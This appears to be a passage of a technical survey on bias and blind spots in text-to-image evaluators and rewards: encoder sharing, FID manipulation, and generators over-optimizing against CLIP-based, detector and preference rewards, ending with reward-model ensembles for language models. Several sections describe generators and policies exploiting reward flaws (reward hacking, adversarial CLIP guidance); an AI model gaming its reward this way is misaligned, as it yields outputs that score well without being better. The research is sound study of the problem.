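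An evaluator that shares a generator's encoder may favour that generator by scoring its images higher than equally good images from elsewhere. It may also miss the errors that the shared encoder misses. Suppose generators A and B each draw 60% of their images correctly, but A's errors are all misplaced objects and B's are all wrong colours. Evaluator a shares A's encoder and cannot detect position errors, while evaluator b shares B's encoder and cannot detect colour errors. If each evaluator gives 1 to an image in which it finds no error and 0 otherwise, a gives A an average of 1.0 and B an average of 0.6, while b gives A 0.6 and B 1.0. Changing the evaluator therefore reverses the ranking, even though neither evaluator favours a generator.

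Now suppose that both evaluators detect every error, but each adds 0.1 to all images from the generator that shares its encoder. Evaluator a then scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, and b again does the reverse. With s(g, e) for the average score that evaluator e gives generator g, both cases make this difference positive:

$$D = [s(A,a) - s(B,a)] - [s(A,b) - s(B,b)]$$

Differences in the generators' overall quality and the evaluators' leniency cancel out of D. But D does not distinguish between an evaluator that favours one generator and one that misses errors. Separating the two requires people to label each image right or wrong. An evaluator that favours A gives A's correct images higher scores than B's correct images, while one that misses errors gives high scores to wrong images from either generator.

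A fixed score bonus distorts comparisons between generators, but it doesn't affect best-of-N selection, where all the candidates come from one generator and get the same bonus. An error that the evaluator misses can affect best-of-N selection, because an image with that error can be chosen. It distorts comparisons between generators only if they make that error at different rates.

### The rank reversal in SelfEval

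Rambhatla and Misra compared two latent diffusion models, one with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other with that of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. They used prompts from DrawBench, COCO and Winoground, a benchmark of caption pairs that use the same words in a different order. Whichever of the two CLIP models scored the images, the generator that used that model's text encoder ranked higher on all three prompt sets.

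Rambhatla and Misra suggest that images from a generator with a particular CLIP text encoder "may still contain some residual information" that raises their score under the same CLIP, but they did not test this. The evaluator would then be favouring those images, but missed errors could produce the same reversal. If the L/14 generator confuses left and right because its text vectors for the two hardly differ, the L/14 evaluator may not lower the score, while another evaluator might detect some of those errors.

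The evidence is also limited to one pair of generators and one pair of evaluators, so D would be positive about half the time even if the differences between the evaluators' scores were unrelated to encoder sharing. The three prompt sets add little because the same four models appear in each.

The ranking also reversed under Mutual Information Divergence (MID), a metric that uses CLIP features to estimate how much information an image and its prompt share. On the Winoground prompts, MID with CLIP ViT-B/32 gave the L/14 generator 27.77 and the H/14 generator 29.25. With ViT-L/14, the scores were 25.70 and 23.53. Rambhatla and Misra treat higher scores as better, so MID with ViT-L/14 ranked the generator that shares its encoder first. But their table marks lower scores as better, which would reverse both rankings. If higher is better, MID with ViT-B/32 ranked the generator with the OpenCLIP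 encoder first, so an advantage for shared weights may not extend to smaller models of the same family.

### What CLIP misses on the same tasks

To measure CLIP's own errors, Rambhatla and Misra gave CLIP ViT-L/14 real images and had it choose the correct caption from several. The table shows its accuracy in percent. Attribute binding means matching properties to the right objects. In the word-order task, CLIP has to pick the correct sentence from among scrambled ones.

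| Task | Guessing | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 50 | 55.4 |
| Colour | 25 | 85.2 |
| Counting | 25 | 67.8 |
| Shape | 33 | 91.1 |
| Position | 25 | 40.5 |
| Word order | 20 | 51.0 |

Rambhatla and Misra describe CLIP as close to random on everything except colour and shape. That description fits its results on attribute binding but not on counting, where it scored 67.8% against a chance level of 25%. CLIP still scored a wrong caption above the right one for about a third of the counting images and almost 60% of the position images, and errors at that rate can seriously distort an evaluation. About a quarter of DrawBench's prompts test attribute binding, counting, position or corrupted text.

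These figures come from real images, so favouring does not affect them. They show which errors CLIP tends to miss, but not how often it misses them in generated images.

### Generators with CLIP and T5 encoders

Rambhatla and Misra also compared generators that use CLIP text encoders with generators that use T5. They tested one pair that generates pixels directly and one pair of latent diffusion models. People judged images for 250 prompts per task and could answer that one image, both or neither matched the prompt. The table counts only votes for a single image.

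| Task | Pixel, CLIP | Pixel, T5 | Latent, CLIP | Latent, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 24 | 117 | 14 | 140 |
| Colour | 29 | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Counting | 41 | 69 | 11 | 140 |
| Shape | 30 | 7 | 25 | 48 |
| Position | 19 | 72 | 21 | 73 |

People preferred the T5 generator in nine of the ten comparisons, but only the two pixel generators were trained on the same data. The latent generator with CLIP used public weights trained on five billion public images, so its loss of 140 to 11 on counting may have little to do with its text encoder. Between the pixel generators, the margin on counting was only 69 to 41. Even in that pair, the T5 generator was larger (7.5 billion parameters against 4.2 billion) and had a different architecture.

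People's votes allow a rough check on whether CLIPScore favours generators with a CLIP text encoder. If it strongly favoured them, it would often rank them above the T5 generators, but it did so in only three of the ten comparisons. People agreed with it in one of these, shape in the pixel pair. The other two, counting in the pixel pair and colour in the latent pair, were its only disagreements with people. They are weak evidence of favouring, because people chose T5 in nine of the ten comparisons, so nearly any disagreement had to favour the CLIP generator. If CLIPScore does favour CLIP generators, the effect was usually smaller than the difference in quality.

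Two evaluators that use language models did no better than CLIPScore, which picked the generator people preferred in eight of the ten comparisons. VPEval, in which a language model directs several vision models, picked it in five, and LLMScore, in which a language model writes a score with reasons, picked it in seven. On counting in the latent pair, VPEval scored the CLIP generator at 64.7 and the T5 generator at 18.9, although people favored the T5 generator by 140 votes to 11. Rambhatla and Misra blame such failures on language models that invent details.

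### Scoring a generator by its own likelihood

SelfEval, the method that Rambhatla and Misra propose instead, uses no outside evaluator. It takes a real image $x_0$ with one correct caption and several wrong ones, and estimates how probable the generator finds the image under each caption. To do this, it adds noise to the image in T steps. The generator then removes the noise step by step, guided by caption c, and at each step the method computes the probability that the generator assigns to the actual, less noisy version $x_{t-1}$. With $\bar{x}_t$ for the generator's own partly denoised image, the estimate over N draws of noise is, up to a constant factor,

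$$p(x_0 \mid c) \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} p(x_T^n) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}^n \mid \bar{x}_t^n, c)$$

The caption with the highest estimate counts as the generator's answer. Rambhatla and Misra used ten draws and 100 steps.

SelfEval removes an important weakness of a shared encoder. The correct captions come from labelled datasets, so the generator cannot score well merely by being consistent with its own errors. If its text encoder gives "left" and "right" the same vector, two captions that differ only in that word get the same likelihood, and the generator scores no better than guessing. However, SelfEval does not examine the images the generator draws. If objects merge during drawing, as Wadhwa and colleagues suggest, the score may not reflect it.

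Rambhatla and Misra report that SelfEval was the only metric whose ranking correlated positively with human votes for both pixel and latent generators. It picked the same winner as human voters in eight of ten comparisons, the same number as CLIPScore. The differences in SelfEval score between generators were small, at most 3.1 percentage points. Its counting scores ranged from 22.8% to 26.3%, where chance is 25%. In a separate test of one generator with three random seeds, colour accuracy was 34.0%, 26.0% and 31.7%. The main results average three samples, which reduces this noise but may not remove it.

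On Winoground, the two T5 generators chose the right caption for 28% and 29% of images, and the two CLIP generators for 17% and 23%. The method therefore separates the two kinds of generator, but even the T5 generators did slightly worse than CLIP ViT-L/14 itself, which chose correctly for 30%.

### Metrics that generators had trained on

The problem is older than CLIP-based generators. Before 2021, researchers usually measured prompt-matching with R-Precision, which ranks 100 captions by their similarity to a generated image and counts how often the true caption comes first. The similarity was computed with DAMSM, a pair of image and text encoders trained on the benchmark's own images and captions. Many generators of the time were also trained to increase DAMSM similarity, so R-Precision scored them on the same similarity they had been optimized for.

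In *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Park, Azadi and colleagues replaced DAMSM with a CLIP model that they fine-tuned on the same bird and flower datasets. They tested DM-GAN and ControlGAN, which were trained with DAMSM, and DF-GAN, which was not. The table gives R-Precision in percent for captions whose adjective-noun combinations occurred in training.

| Generator | Trained with DAMSM | Bird colours, DAMSM | Bird colours, CLIP | Flower shapes, DAMSM | Flower shapes, CLIP |
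|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | Yes | 64.6 | 53.5 | 61.2 | 49.1 |
| ControlGAN | Yes | 56.4 | 39.5 | 56.1 | 33.2 |
| DF-GAN | No | 32.8 | 29.1 | 41.5 | 43.5 |

On flower shapes, ControlGAN led DF-GAN by 14.5 points under DAMSM but trailed it by 10.4 under CLIP. On bird colours, ControlGAN led under both metrics, so at least some of its advantage did not depend on the metric. This comparison is better evidence of evaluator bias than the SelfEval reversal because DF-GAN serves as a control, and its scores hardly changed. DM-GAN and ControlGAN were also more closely tied to the metric, since they trained directly against its encoders rather than only using them to encode prompts.

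Changing the encoder helped much less with missed errors. Park and colleagues showed five people an image from DM-GAN with two captions that differed in an adjective, and compared their choices with the metrics'. On flower colours, CLIP matched people's choices 65% of the time and DAMSM 52%, while one person agreed with the other four 80% of the time. On shapes, CLIP matched people's choices only 52% of the time for both birds and flowers, which is close to chance, while people agreed with one another about 69% of the time. An evaluator can therefore be independent of the generator and still miss many of these errors.

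When a generator outscores real photographs, the metric may be favouring it. *DSE-GAN* (2022) notes that many generators had R-Precision scores well above those of real images, and attributes this to the reuse of the metric's encoders in training. *Layout-Bridging Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) reports the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, with and without the DAMSM training loss, because the score and the loss both use the image classifier Inception-V3.

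*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's images get higher CLIP-based R-Precision than the original photographs, and attributes this to the text encoder that Stable Diffusion shares with CLIP. Another possible explanation is that generated images often show little beyond what the prompt mentions, and CLIP may score such images higher whatever their source. In the same paper, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on better captions raised R-Precision from 92.8 to 93.8, while the share of images that people judged valid rose from 29% to 48%. People judged images for 200 prompts, some from DrawBench, so the two measurements may not cover the same prompts.

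A generator can also use CLIP while it draws. *GLIDE* (2021), which describes a diffusion model from OpenAI, tested CLIP guidance. At every denoising step, this shifts the image in the direction that most increases its similarity to the caption:

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\left(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\right)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the generator's next step, f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, and s sets the guidance strength. The alternative, classifier-free guidance, uses no CLIP model and instead exaggerates the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the prompt.

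CLIP guidance raised CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. The GLIDE team suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the evaluating CLIP, meaning images that score highly without matching the prompt better, and asked people to compare the results. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, classifier-free guidance scored 110.9 for matching the caption, CLIP guidance 29.3 and no guidance −106.2. CLIP guidance therefore improved the match, but by less than its CLIP scores implied. For realism, it scored only slightly higher than no guidance (−73.2 against −88.6), while classifier-free guidance scored 82.7. The CLIP scores were inflated even though the guiding CLIP was a separate model with different weights, which OpenAI had trained on noisy images.

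### Shared ImageNet features

The clearest experiments on favouring come from a metric that ignores prompts altogether. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Inception-V3, which learned to sort photographs into the classes of the ImageNet dataset, turns every image into 2,048 features. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance of the features of real (r) and generated (g) images, the distance is

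$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how far FID can fall without the images improving. They generated 250,000 images with one generator, weighted them to minimise FID, and sampled 50,000 images using those weights. They did not change the generator. They then recomputed the distance with other encoders.

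| Encoder used for the distance | How it was trained | Change for faces | Change for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet classes | −66% | −63% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | −37% | −42% |
| SwAV | Images without labels | −13% | −9% |
| CLIP | Images and captions | −4% | −11% |

More than half of the improvement remained when the encoder changed to ResNet-50, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same classes. Little remained with SwAV or CLIP. Evaluators can therefore share a weakness because their encoders were trained on the same data and task, even if they share no parameters. Visible flaws were about equally common in the images given the highest and lowest weights, which supports the view that most of the gain did not reflect better images. The remaining 4% for faces could be a small real improvement.

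ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the parts of a portrait that affect FID most are outside the face, such as seat belts and bow ties. Matching how often such objects appear lowers FID, while distortions of the face may hardly raise it, a blind spot that exists alongside FID's tendency to favour certain generators.

Projected FastGAN was trained using an EfficientNet, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell generated images from real ones. Its FID on faces was about as good as that of StyleGAN2, which was trained without a pretrained network, but its faces were visibly more distorted. An earlier human study had also found them worse, as did the Fréchet distance computed with CLIP features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming improvements in FID with an encoder that was not trained on ImageNet.

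### Tuning one generator towards five encoders

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, extended the comparison to newer encoders such as DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. They trained five versions of one generator, which produces images of a given ImageNet class, each to minimise the Fréchet distance under a different encoder. They kept running averages of the features' means and covariances, updated with batches of 1,024 images, so that they could estimate the distance reliably without generating tens of thousands of images at every step.

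Raw distances under different encoders are not comparable, so Yang and colleagues divided each by the distance that real validation photographs get under the same encoder. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as real photographs are, and lower is better. The MAE encoder learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. None of the versions trained on CLIP.

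| Version | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP 2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Tuned to Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| Tuned to ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 |
| Tuned to DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| Tuned to MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
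| Tuned to SigLIP 2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Every version gets the best score under the encoder it was tuned to. Tuning to DINOv2 reduced the DINOv2 ratio by 79% but the CLIP ratio by only 32%, and made the Inception ratio 47% worse. The gain under the training encoder therefore overstates the improvement, but some of the improvement is real, because the CLIP ratio also fell even though CLIP was not used in training.

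Inception and CLIP rank the five tuned versions in exactly opposite orders. The version tuned to SigLIP 2 does best under CLIP, which may partly be explained by both encoders being trained to match images with text. That similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the version tuned to MAE, which was trained without text, comes second under CLIP.

Yang and colleagues judged by eye that the versions tuned to newer encoders drew objects with better structure than the one tuned to Inception. Their human study tested only generators tuned to three encoders at once (SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE). People preferred these to the untuned generators but still chose real photographs over the best of them. That generator nevertheless had a better FID than the real photographs, 0.77 against 1.68.

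To reduce reliance on one encoder, Yang and colleagues average the ratios from all six. The comparison is still not neutral, because many recent generators are trained to reproduce features from a pretrained encoder, often DINOv2, which is one of the six. Among latent generators that produce an image in many steps, those trained this way scored between 3.0 and 5.7 on the average, and the others scored between 5.5 and 8.4. Part of that difference may reflect real quality, and part may come from matching an encoder that is also used for scoring. Leaving each generator's training encoder out of its average would help separate the two effects.

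### Evaluators tuned on human preferences

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward could have lost some of their encoders' flaws during training on human preferences. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that an old flaw survives this training, namely a tendency to mark down detailed images. They explain it by a rough formula for the CLIP score of image v and text t:

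$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\left(I(v;t) + I(v\mid t)\right)}}$$

I(v;t) is the information that image and text share, I(t) is the information in the text, and I(v|t) is what the image contains beyond the text. Adding detail to the image increases I(v|t), which appears only in the denominator, so the score falls even if the image still shows everything in the prompt. This is an analogy for cosine similarity, not a derivation of it, but it leads to a testable prediction.

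Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had a language model add details of style and texture. Six generators produced images from both versions. CLIP, BLIP's matching score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all gave the more detailed images lower average scores, for every generator. Many of the differences were slight. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, for example, PickScore fell from 22.03 to 22.01 and HPSv2 from 0.277 to 0.276. ImageReward fell most for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.19 to −0.08.

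PickScore and HPSv2 gave the opposite result in a second test, in which Ba and colleagues paired detailed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with images that people had preferred in an older dataset. PickScore chose the detailed image in 75% of pairs and HPSv2 in 72%, compared with 58% for ImageReward and 53% for CLIP. The detailed images came from a newer generator, whose better quality may have outweighed any penalty for detail. The comparison within each generator is therefore the better test, and it shows a small but consistent penalty.

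The penalty may not be an error. No one voted on the detailed images in these pairs, because Ba and colleagues ranked them first by design. Experts checked a sample of 1,000 and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but this does not show that people would prefer them. If a user asks for a cat and the image adds a misty castle, there is some reason to give it a lower score for matching the prompt.

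The LAION aesthetic score, which uses CLIP's image features but not the prompt, rose for the detailed images from all six generators. CLIP's image features therefore reflect the added detail, and the lower scores arise when an evaluator compares the image with a short text. ImageReward is built on BLIP, but it gives the detailed images lower scores just as PickScore does, so evaluators that perform the same task can make the same error without sharing an encoder.

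Using the same encoder differently can also change the score. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) keeps CLIP's weights but, as Mostajabdaveh and Zhou do, uses patch features, taken before the last layer mixes them. It scores each attribute separately, so that attributes do not compete, by comparing the prompts "This is a photo of [attribute]" and "This is a photo without [attribute]". The method compares whole sets of generated and real images and can reveal, for instance, that a generator places an object in the same region too often. CLIP handles the word "without" in the second prompt badly. Lu and colleagues respond that the two prompts only have to differ in a meaningful direction, which is a weaker requirement than understanding the negation.

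## Training and selecting images against a reward with blind spots

Selecting images by an evaluator's score, or training a generator on that score, can make the errors the evaluator misses more common. The size of this effect is easiest to see when one generator is trained on several rewards.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues ran this experiment with Janus-Pro, the unified model that encodes prompts with its own language model. One run used HPS, the CLIP-based preference score. Another used Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for objects named in a text. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector. Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores, but they plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores collapse soon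 afterwards.

Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of technical image quality. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. PickScore has the same backbone as HPSv2, OpenCLIP ViT-H, according to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), but raising HPS did not automatically raise PickScore.

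The images changed in ways that fit each reward. The HPS run produced oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, while the detector and ORM runs produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. All four runs also produced distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Training improved the images overall in some cases. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Training the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on any of the four rewards raised all three scores. Training the seven-billion-parameter version on HPS raised aesthetic quality from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42. The smaller model started much lower on all three scores, so it had more room to improve, even with a flawed reward.

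### Distortions that every reward missed

To test whether the rewards could detect the distortions at all, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one contained visible distortions. A reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Built on | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
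|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | Vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ArtifactReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The low accuracies have different causes. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs, but ranked about three quarters of the remaining pairs correctly. Equal scores neither discourage nor encourage distortions when a generator is trained on them. HPS never gave equal scores, and its 108 to 94 split is within the range expected from guessing. The aesthetic score was higher for the distorted image in 58% of pairs, so training on it would tend to make distortions more common.

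Tied scores also weaken a picker. *Flash-BoN* used a vision-language model to rate each image from 1 to 10. Several candidates shared the top score for more than 80% of prompts, and at least 20 shared it for about 30% of prompts. Best-of-N then chooses at random among the tied images, unless the picker also compares images in pairs, as Flash-BoN does.

None of HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM reliably penalized distortions. They have different encoders and training methods, so a shared encoder cannot explain this. A more likely reason is that their makers built them for other purposes. A detector still classifies a racket with a bent frame as a racket, and the image still matches its prompt. ImageReward did better, perhaps because its annotators had also rated how faithfully images were rendered, as *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports.

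ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues added, supports this explanation. It asks an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic search used about 200 labelled images to improve the question's wording. If any of those images also appear in the test pairs, the 0.80 result is somewhat too high. Still, a general model could detect many of the distortions once asked about them.

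GPT-4o gave the larger Janus-Pro a higher realism score in all four runs when ArtifactReward was added, with the largest gain in the HPS run (from 0.47 to 0.66). The judge and the added reward are different models, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting Qwen2.5-VL. The aesthetic score fell in three of the four runs, which may partly reflect less saturated colours.

### Earlier evidence of over-optimization

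Researchers had seen similar effects in older generators. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, studied four rewards with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people labeled each of 27,500 images as matching its prompt or not. One set of prompts specified one to six objects of a single kind, and another specified two different objects. The table shows each reward's AUROC, which is how often it scores a correct image above a wrong one for the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5.

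| Reward | Built on | Counting | Two different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | BLIP-2 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | ImageReward and PickScore | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 encodes its prompts with OpenCLIP ViT-H, so of the four existing rewards, PickScore has the closest tie to the generator. PickScore was still the best of the four at detecting the generator's counting errors. Preference training and a larger encoder evidently mattered more here than independence from the generator.

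Kim and colleagues then optimized against each reward. With best-of-N sampling, the images selected with BLIP-2 got worse as N rose from 16 to 256, and some selected with CLIP became less realistic. They also fine-tuned the generator on the ten highest-scoring of its 100 images per prompt and, separately, by reinforcement learning. The resulting images sometimes lacked a requested object, included one the prompt didn't mention or showed the wrong number of objects. The evidence for these failures is mainly selected examples. *ROCM* (2025) reports the same pattern. As the penalty that keeps a generator near its starting point weakened, preference for its images first rose and then fell.

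TextNorm, the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose, also scores the image against contrasting prompts. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". With r for the original reward, y for the image, x₀ for the prompt, x₁ to x_m for the alternatives and τ for a scaling constant, the new reward is

$$r^X(x_0, y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r(x_i,y)/\tau}}$$

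Anything that raises an image's score equally for every prompt, such as a general preference for its style, cancels out, leaving only how much better the image fits the requested prompt than the alternative prompts. The method can therefore amplify a weak signal about the number of objects, but it has nothing to amplify if the original reward gives an image the same score for "two dogs" and "three dogs".

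People preferred images from the generator fine-tuned on TextNorm's ten highest-scoring images to those from generators tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. When people judged how well images matched the prompt, the TextNorm generator won about twice as many comparisons as it lost. Reinforcement learning increased that lead but made the images look worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly concerned the match between image and prompt, so the reward could still miss flaws in how the images looked.

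### Replacing the reward on position

In 2026, two teams built rewards for position, where CLIP-based scores are weakest. To make training pairs for SpatialScore, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 write a prompt with several spatial relations and then change one or more of them. The same generator produced an image for each version, so that the two would be similar in style and quality. People removed pairs in which the first image did not match the original prompt.

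On 365 test pairs made in a similar way, PickScore preferred the correct image 50.9% of the time, ImageReward 47.9% and HPSv2.1 46.3%. With so few pairs, none of these differs clearly from guessing. VQAScore reached 60.3%, GPT-5 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1% and SpatialScore 95.8%. SpatialScore had an advantage because it was trained on pairs of the same kind.

Tang and colleagues then trained FLUX.1-dev on SpatialScore. Its average SpatialScore rose from 2.18 to 7.81, but it was trained to raise that score. The results on UniGenBench++, a benchmark which Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, are better evidence. Accuracy on two-dimensional layouts rose from 77% to 88% for short prompts and from 82% to 89% for long ones. Tang and colleagues ran these tests themselves, but the judge came from a different maker and had also done well on their position pairs.

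They compared this generator with a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on GenEval's detector-based reward. That version improved on short prompts about basic spatial relations in another benchmark, TIIF-Bench. But on long prompts in UniGenBench++, its accuracy on two-dimensional layouts fell from 82% to 45%, and some images lacked objects named in the prompt. GenEval's prompts name only one or two kinds of object, so the reward did nothing to preserve the ability to follow longer prompts.

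Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare rewards more directly in *SpatialReward*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of six rewards in turn, using the same settings and the same 100,000 prompts. Their own reward, also called SpatialReward, uses a language model to break the prompt into requirements and detectors to locate the objects. Qwen2.5-VL then receives the detected positions and reasons step by step about whether the required spatial relation holds. The score is lower if the image contains things that must not appear.

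The table gives GenEval scores. The third column is the position score divided by the score for drawing two requested objects. This roughly estimates how often the objects are placed correctly when both are present, but the two scores come from different prompts, so the estimate isn't exact.

| Reward used in training | Two objects | Position | Position ÷ two objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
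| None | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Legibility of written text | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| PickScore | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| SpatialReward | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Training on PickScore made the generator much better at including both objects and at counting, but hardly improved how it positioned them. A reward based only on the text in an image improved positioning slightly more. This fits the encoder tests, where CLIP-type models did better on number than on position.

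The results for ImageReward are harder to explain. It scored at chance on Tang and colleagues' pairs, yet training on it raised the position score from 0.28 to 0.70. The difference may come from the prompts, since Tang and colleagues' are long and contain several relations, while GenEval's name only two objects. ImageReward may also distinguish above from below but not left from right, which is harder for CLIP-type encoders. A generator that always got the vertical relations right and got a third to a half of the horizontal ones right would score 0.67 to 0.75 in the third column, close to the observed 0.76. Separate scores for vertical and horizontal relations would test this.

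Zhou and colleagues measured these gains themselves. GenEval and SpatialReward both use an object detector, so some of the final score of 0.98 may come from images that suit detectors. The researchers also had people label 500 GPT-4o images for spatial correctness. SpatialReward's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the labels, compared with 0.48 for ImageReward and 0.42 for CLIPScore. Because these images did not come from the retrained generator, the result does not confirm that people would see the generator's improvement.

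CLIPScore can reach a correlation of 0.42 even if its encoder ignores position, because an image can also fail a spatial prompt by missing an object, which CLIPScore can detect. This may also explain why *CARINOX* (2025) ranks HPS second only to VQAScore for agreement with people on two-dimensional spatial prompts. Tang and colleagues' pairs are a stricter test because the two prompts in each pair name the same objects.

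### What the repairs show about the old rewards

Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that the signal missing from PickScore limited what training could achieve. Every run used the same generator, prompts and training method, and with another reward the generator learned to place two objects almost perfectly.

The experiment does not show that PickScore caused the generator's original errors, because the position score was already 0.28 before this training began and barely changed with PickScore. It also does not isolate the effect of PickScore's encoder, since SpatialReward differs in its training data, detectors and prompt handling as well. When Zhou and colleagues removed the detectors, the overall GenEval score fell from 95.2% to 70.3%.

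HPSv3 and SpatialScore are both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so comparing them holds the backbone constant. HPSv3, trained on about a million human preferences, chose the correct image in 65.2% of Tang and colleagues' pairs, while SpatialScore, trained on 80,000 spatial pairs, did so in 95.8%. For this backbone, most of the blind spot therefore depends on what the reward was trained to detect.

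The matching experiment for CLIP would be to fine-tune PickScore on the same spatial pairs. If its accuracy stayed near 50%, the likely cause would be the encoder or the single similarity score. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou failed to teach CLIP left and right by fine-tuning, which suggests that PickScore would improve little.

### Ensembles with shared and separate pretraining

Replacing a reward requires knowing what it misses, but an ensemble might catch errors that nobody has identified, provided that its members do not all miss them. The cleanest test of how shared pretraining affects ensembles used language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned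 each copy five times with different seeds, making 25 reward models per size for each task.

The tasks were summarizing online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source. On ordinary validation data, the 25 models in a group were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on the task of summarizing online posts, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

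The reward models disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of several outputs, models from the same pretraining run also scored the winner too highly, while models from other runs scored it clearly lower. On two of the tasks, two models from different runs chose different winners out of 16 outputs more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak.

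Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all came from one pretraining run, while each member of a pretraining ensemble came from a different run. Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the researchers added a small penalty to keep the members' scores on a comparable scale. On the summarizing task, outputs selected by a single large reward model beat those of the original model 85.3% of the time. A fine-tuning ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and a pretraining ensemble to 90%. A larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons.

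That judge had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also preferred the pretraining ensemble on summaries. On assistant answers selected by best-of-N, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, although both beat single models. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge did, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward can miss some of it.

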